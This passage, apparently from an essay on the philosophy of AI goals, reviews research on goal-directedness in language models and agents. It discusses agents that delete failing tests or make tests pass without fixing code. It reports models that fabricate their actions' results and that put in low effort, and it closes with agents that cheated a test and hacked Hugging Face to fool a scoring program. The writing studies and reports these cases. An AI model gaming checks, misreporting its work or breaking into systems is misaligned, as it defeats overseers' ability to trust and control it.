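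The trivial reading returns if the observer can choose any goal. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions. They avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. The observer has to decide which goals qualify, and the answer is not always obvious. The position of a clock's hand, for example, is both something the clock does and something in the room that people look at. A system may also be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure, and its score will then be misleadingly low.

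MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not always distinguish ends from means. If a system's decisions affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing those situations, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from goals that only correlate with them.

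An observer could use the measure to ask whether a software agent wants to fix the program or only to make the tests pass. Suppose the agent makes 100 equally important decisions, each between two options. In 80 of them, the same option serves both goals, and the agent always takes it. In the other 20, the goals conflict, and 18 times the agent takes the option that makes the tests pass. "Make the tests pass" then scores about 86 bits and "fix the program" about 32. If the observer had seen only the 80 decisions on which the goals agree, both goals would have scored 80 bits.

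## What tests of goals in language models have found

To compare two possible goals, such as fixing a program and making its tests pass, an observer has to put an agent through many decisions and count how often its choices fit each goal. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models. Before interpreting the results, we have to ask what is supposed to have the goal, which is hardly in question with a simple machine like a kitchen clock.

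### The network, the character and the agent

At least three things could be said to have the goals. The *network* is the set of weights that training produced, and a company may run one network for millions of users at once. The *character* is the speaker that the text presents, usually a polite assistant, but a user can request another, such as a pirate or a swindler. The *agent* is the combination of network, instructions, tools and records that carries out a task.

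Suppose a software agent is given the persona of a cheerful colleague and asked to fix a bug. Fixing that bug can only be a goal of the agent, since the network that runs it is doing thousands of other jobs at the same time. The cheerfulness may belong only to the persona. But if the agent deletes failing tests under every persona and every set of instructions, the habit probably comes from the network. An observer can test this by changing the persona, the instructions or the network while keeping the other two fixed.

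In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued that we can describe a chatbot in everyday psychological terms as long as we take those terms to describe a part it is playing. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model says it has thought of an object, but if the user asks it to generate its last reply again, it may reveal a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They think a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

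An actor who plays Macbeth does not want the crown, but he has wants of his own, such as being paid. A language model that plays a character may have no wants of its own. Yet an agent that plays a thief can move real money if it has access to a bank account. Searle would still call this as-if intentionality. Dennett would say that the agent has the thief's goals, in the only sense he recognizes, if it keeps up the part and the part lets us predict its actions in many situations.

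### Reading a language agent as a believer

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a backstory and a file of memories in plain English. A program picks out the important memories and feeds them to the language model GPT-3.5, which writes a plan for the next day. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met all the others, invited them to the party, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan it.

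*Interpretationism* is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense in light of them. Davidson and Dennett both held versions of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a party, little would unify the resident's many conversations or explain why the party took shape. This is close to Bennett's condition, which the thermostat did not meet. The example also shows which candidate has the goal, because the same language model wrote plans for all the residents, while the party was in one resident's backstory. The network alone therefore can't be what wanted the party.

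Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for an agent's belief that it is raining is a sentence to that effect in its file, and that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". Searle could answer that these are English sentences with derived intentionality, like the items on a shopping list. Unlike a shopping list, however, the file, the program and the model together produce the invitations. Searle would still deny that they understand any of it, for the same reason he denies that the Chinese room understands Chinese. Millikan could say that the sentence about the party has a function, because Park and his colleagues put it there to steer the resident, and that it fails to perform that function if the resident forgets the party.

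On some theories of desire, Smallville's residents would not count as wanting anything. If wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure when one seems to get it, then a system that feels nothing wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories have no such requirement, and that someone could act purely out of duty without any pleasure.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that interpretationists should count a language model's ability to invent names as direct evidence that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. A library contains only the names that its authors used, but a language model can make up a name for something and then use it to refer to that thing. The paper argues that this is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing how it works. That is a low standard,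 because anything a model does is hard to explain in terms of its billions of weights.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet important conditions of several theories of representation, including teleosemantic theories such as Millikan's. But a system could represent the world in detail, as an atlas does, without being disposed to do anything in particular.

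### The charge that the stance misleads

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks the intentional stance has caused a major problem, which is that people instinctively assume that anything that can hold a conversation has beliefs and feelings. He thinks this is false of language models, because what happens inside them can be described completely and accurately in terms of digital electronics alone. He adds that the models reinforce the illusion by writing "I feel" and "I believe", which are common phrases in their training data. "Stochastic Parrots", an older paper quoted in ACM Queue, similarly warns that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none".

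The argument from electronics would also rule out desires in people. Dennett's Martians could give a complete physical account of a stockbroker's body without mentioning shares, and he could still want to buy some. Worden's point about the phrases is stronger. If a model writes "I want to help" because people often write such things, the sentence is poor evidence of a desire. Developers may also have trained the model to deny having desires, as Worden suspects they have, so a denial is no more reliable, and better evidence has to come from what models do.

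Worden's strongest argument is that we can't predict from tests alone how a large neural network will behave in new cases. A program that multiplies by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin might pass 120 tests and still fail the next. We trust a pocket calculator because a short theory of how it works covers all the cases we haven't tried. He thinks nobody could have such a theory of a large neural network.

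If we say that a software agent "wants to repair the fault", we are predicting how it will behave, including in cases nobody has tried. Worden is right that nothing we know about the weights guarantees such predictions, but Dennett claimed only that we can count how often they succeed. Success in a narrow range of cases is weak evidence about others, so a test has to vary the circumstances.

Tests that vary a model's circumstances can be hard to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard at best to say what a current language model believes, and that there may be no definite answer. They compare models with animals. A dog that has seen its owner put a ball in a cupboard will look for it there whether or not a stranger is in the room, but a few sentences of context can change what a model seems to believe.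 Suppose a model says that Leeds is in Yorkshire, then reads a story in which the county boundaries have moved and says that Leeds is in Lancashire. It may be lying, it may have changed its mind, or it may just be going along with the story. They conclude that a model that contradicts what it said in another context may still be honest, because the new context may have altered its belief.

This counts against attributing the belief to the network, which is the same in both conversations. It counts less against attributing the belief to the agent, which includes the story. Interpretationists can say that the agent has a belief that lasts for one conversation, though a shorter-lived belief is less useful for prediction.

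### Whether one ranking fits the choices

If a language model has goals of its own, one might expect its choices to be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each option.

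They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. It gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one question to the next. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

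Utility functions fitted the models' choices better as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave a gamble a value closer to the average value of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which of a museum's paintings the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

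Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. When asked outright, the model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's. It is not obvious whether the model's values are expressed by that denial, which comes from its polite assistant persona, or by the exchange rate, which comes from thousands of choices that nobody had combined before.

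The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a utility function with only a thousand numbers predicts most of the model's choices between them. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But a consistent ranking is evidence of a desire only if it also helps to explain other things the system does. A program that always chose whichever description came first in alphabetical order would fit a single ranking perfectly, but this would not show that it wanted the outcomes it chose.

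Millikan would ask what training selected for. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. If so, the function of the internal states behind the models' choices may be to reproduce what people tend to write about the outcomes, rather than to bring those outcomes about. Searle would say the utilities are only a formula that somebody has fitted to the models' outputs.

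### Several rankings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options because models can favour a position. After averaging, a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the outcomes. Other research has found that wording, option labels and the choice of comparison can also change a model's answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes one way to test for this, which is to reword a choice between medical treatments, for instance by no longer describing the result as a number of people saved.

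In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether inconsistencies remain when wording and order stay fixed. They tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

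Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking, with the same random noise affecting every item, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain in nearly every case. When the wording and order were kept the same, they still did so in every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

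This test is stricter than counting cycles, since a model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break the rule without producing a cycle. Breaking the rule doesn't fully refute the earlier formula, because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ from item to item. If A's utility fluctuates a lot, a model can choose A over C less reliably than B over C. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

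Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several consistent rankings, as an electorate does. Suppose it follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. No single ranking contains a cycle, but the model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They estimated that on dilemmas about a runaway car, Gemma 4 31B effectively used one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B used almost five. Human answers to the same dilemmas needed about two and a half. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B needed about three.

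The highest figures are doubtful, because in trials with artificial data the method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of cities also took almost five rankings. The model probably has several ways of guessing populations, not several systems of values, and the same could be true of its answers about jokes or accidents. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had several preference orderings.

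The result fits Shanahan's picture of a model that can still play any of several characters. For Dennett, a more complicated pattern describes the behavior better here than a simpler one, so there would be no single answer to what the network prefers. The largest models may be more consistent. None of the seven tested had more than about 35 billion weights, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increased with size.

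Models also have trouble judging other people's preferences consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If a model says that someone would pay 12 dollars for one mug and 7 for another, it should also say that 5 dollars would make up for getting the second mug instead of the first. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers.

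### Whether preferred outcomes make a model work harder

People who want something will usually put some effort into getting it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They used seven newer ones: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The experiment went as follows:

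1. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and fitted a ranking in the way Mazeika and colleagues had. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had set aside for checking.
2. They asked the model to write an essay, the abstract of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, as an entry in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome.
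3. The model did each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third.
4. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with which.

The judges chose the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. No model did reliably better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Zhou and Ackerman then changed other things in the instructions to make sure that the quality of the work could vary and that the judges could detect it:

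| Difference between the two sets of instructions | Piece judged | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | The one for the preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | The one with the urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | The "world-class" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | The one for the harmful outcome | 40.5% |

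The models did not always do their best, and they wrote worse for a harmful cause, but their own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote.

There may be innocent explanations. A doctor forced to choose might save one patient over another, yet treat both with equal care. The models may also have given no weight to the promise that a sponsor would pay for saving lives if their essay won. But these explanations make it harder to treat the rankings as goals, because a goal should affect more than the answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates behavior elsewhere.

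Millikan's theory accounts for both halves of the result. Training probably rewarded good writing regardless of who benefited, so it would not have given the rankings a role in controlling effort. It probably did reward reluctance to help with harm, since Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had likely trained models against. Dennett would have to say that these models more clearly want to avoid serving harmful causes than to save people of one nationality. The study left out the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might behave differently.

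### How hard models try

A model may also fail to pursue a goal that someone has explicitly given it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance, and 1 if it does as well as its performance on the separate parts of the task would predict. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully.

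In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from a few imaginary ones to build the tallest possible tower. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is inexact. For an 8-centimetre block, averaging sixteen measurements reduces the typical error from about 0.8 centimetres to about 0.2. Every model took more measurements when its only task was to estimate a block's height than when measuring was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so.

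Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, and in roughly the same order when the researchers made a tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable feature of a model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as its abilities allowed.

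A poor score has several possible explanations, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The model may care little about the tower, plan badly, or have a competing goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues tried to exclude bad planning by measuring abilities separately and reading the records, which showed that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed. They could not exclude competing goals, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. Their experiment measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions.

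On Millikan's account, a habit of stopping early could have its own function if training rewarded brief answers. The model would then fail at the user's task while the habit did what training had selected it to do. Dennett would say that a model that measures once wants a tall tower only to some extent, and he wouldn't expect that extent to have an exact value.

All eight models are out of date. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents people use today.

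### Looking for the goal inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal representations. The model received a text map of a square maze and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It did equally well when they rotated or reflected the maze or swapped the start with the goal, so it wasn't just following a habit such as always going right.

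In some mazes, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys help people make progress in games. Millikan could say that the model, like a frog snapping at a pellet, was following a habit outside the conditions in which it had been useful. An observer who considered only the goal in the instructions would find the detour irrational.

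Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason and trained a *probe*, a second, much smaller network, to reconstruct the maze from it. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but it reconstructed the walls less precisely. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but a probe could predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing.

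The maze that the probe reconstructed may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with a false belief about where things were. But the reconstruction was not a better guide to the model's behaviour overall, since about 82 per cent of all moves were right in the reconstructed maze and about 87 per cent in the real one. This may only mean that the probe was inaccurate.

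Mazeika and colleagues had likewise found that simple probes could predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the Othello network. When Arghal and colleagues tried this, changing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. Only changes across all the layers at once altered the model's choices, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link between the map and the choices as still open.

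That causal link matters most to Millikan, who holds that a state represents the goal's position only if other parts of the system use it and that use has a history of success. Dennett expects a system that copes with many mazes to represent them compactly somehow, but he does not require a map in any particular place. For Searle, the activity is intrinsic to the hardware, but it is a map only for the researchers who read it as one. A causal link would not change his mind, since a thermostat's metal strip has one too.

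### Motives for a break-in

What an agent wants can matter in practice. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from outside OpenAI tried to understand the behaviour of a group of the company's AI agents that had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on a test, then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats.

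Preventing another break-in requires knowing what such agents want. Locking away a test's answers should stop agents that want the answers, but it might not stop agents that want to trick the scoring program. Searle would deny that the agents literally have either motive, but he could agree that one description fits the causes of their behaviour better than the other. Millikan would look at what their training had rewarded. Dennett would suggest leaving the answers unguarded in another test and seeing whether the agents still try to trick the scoring program.
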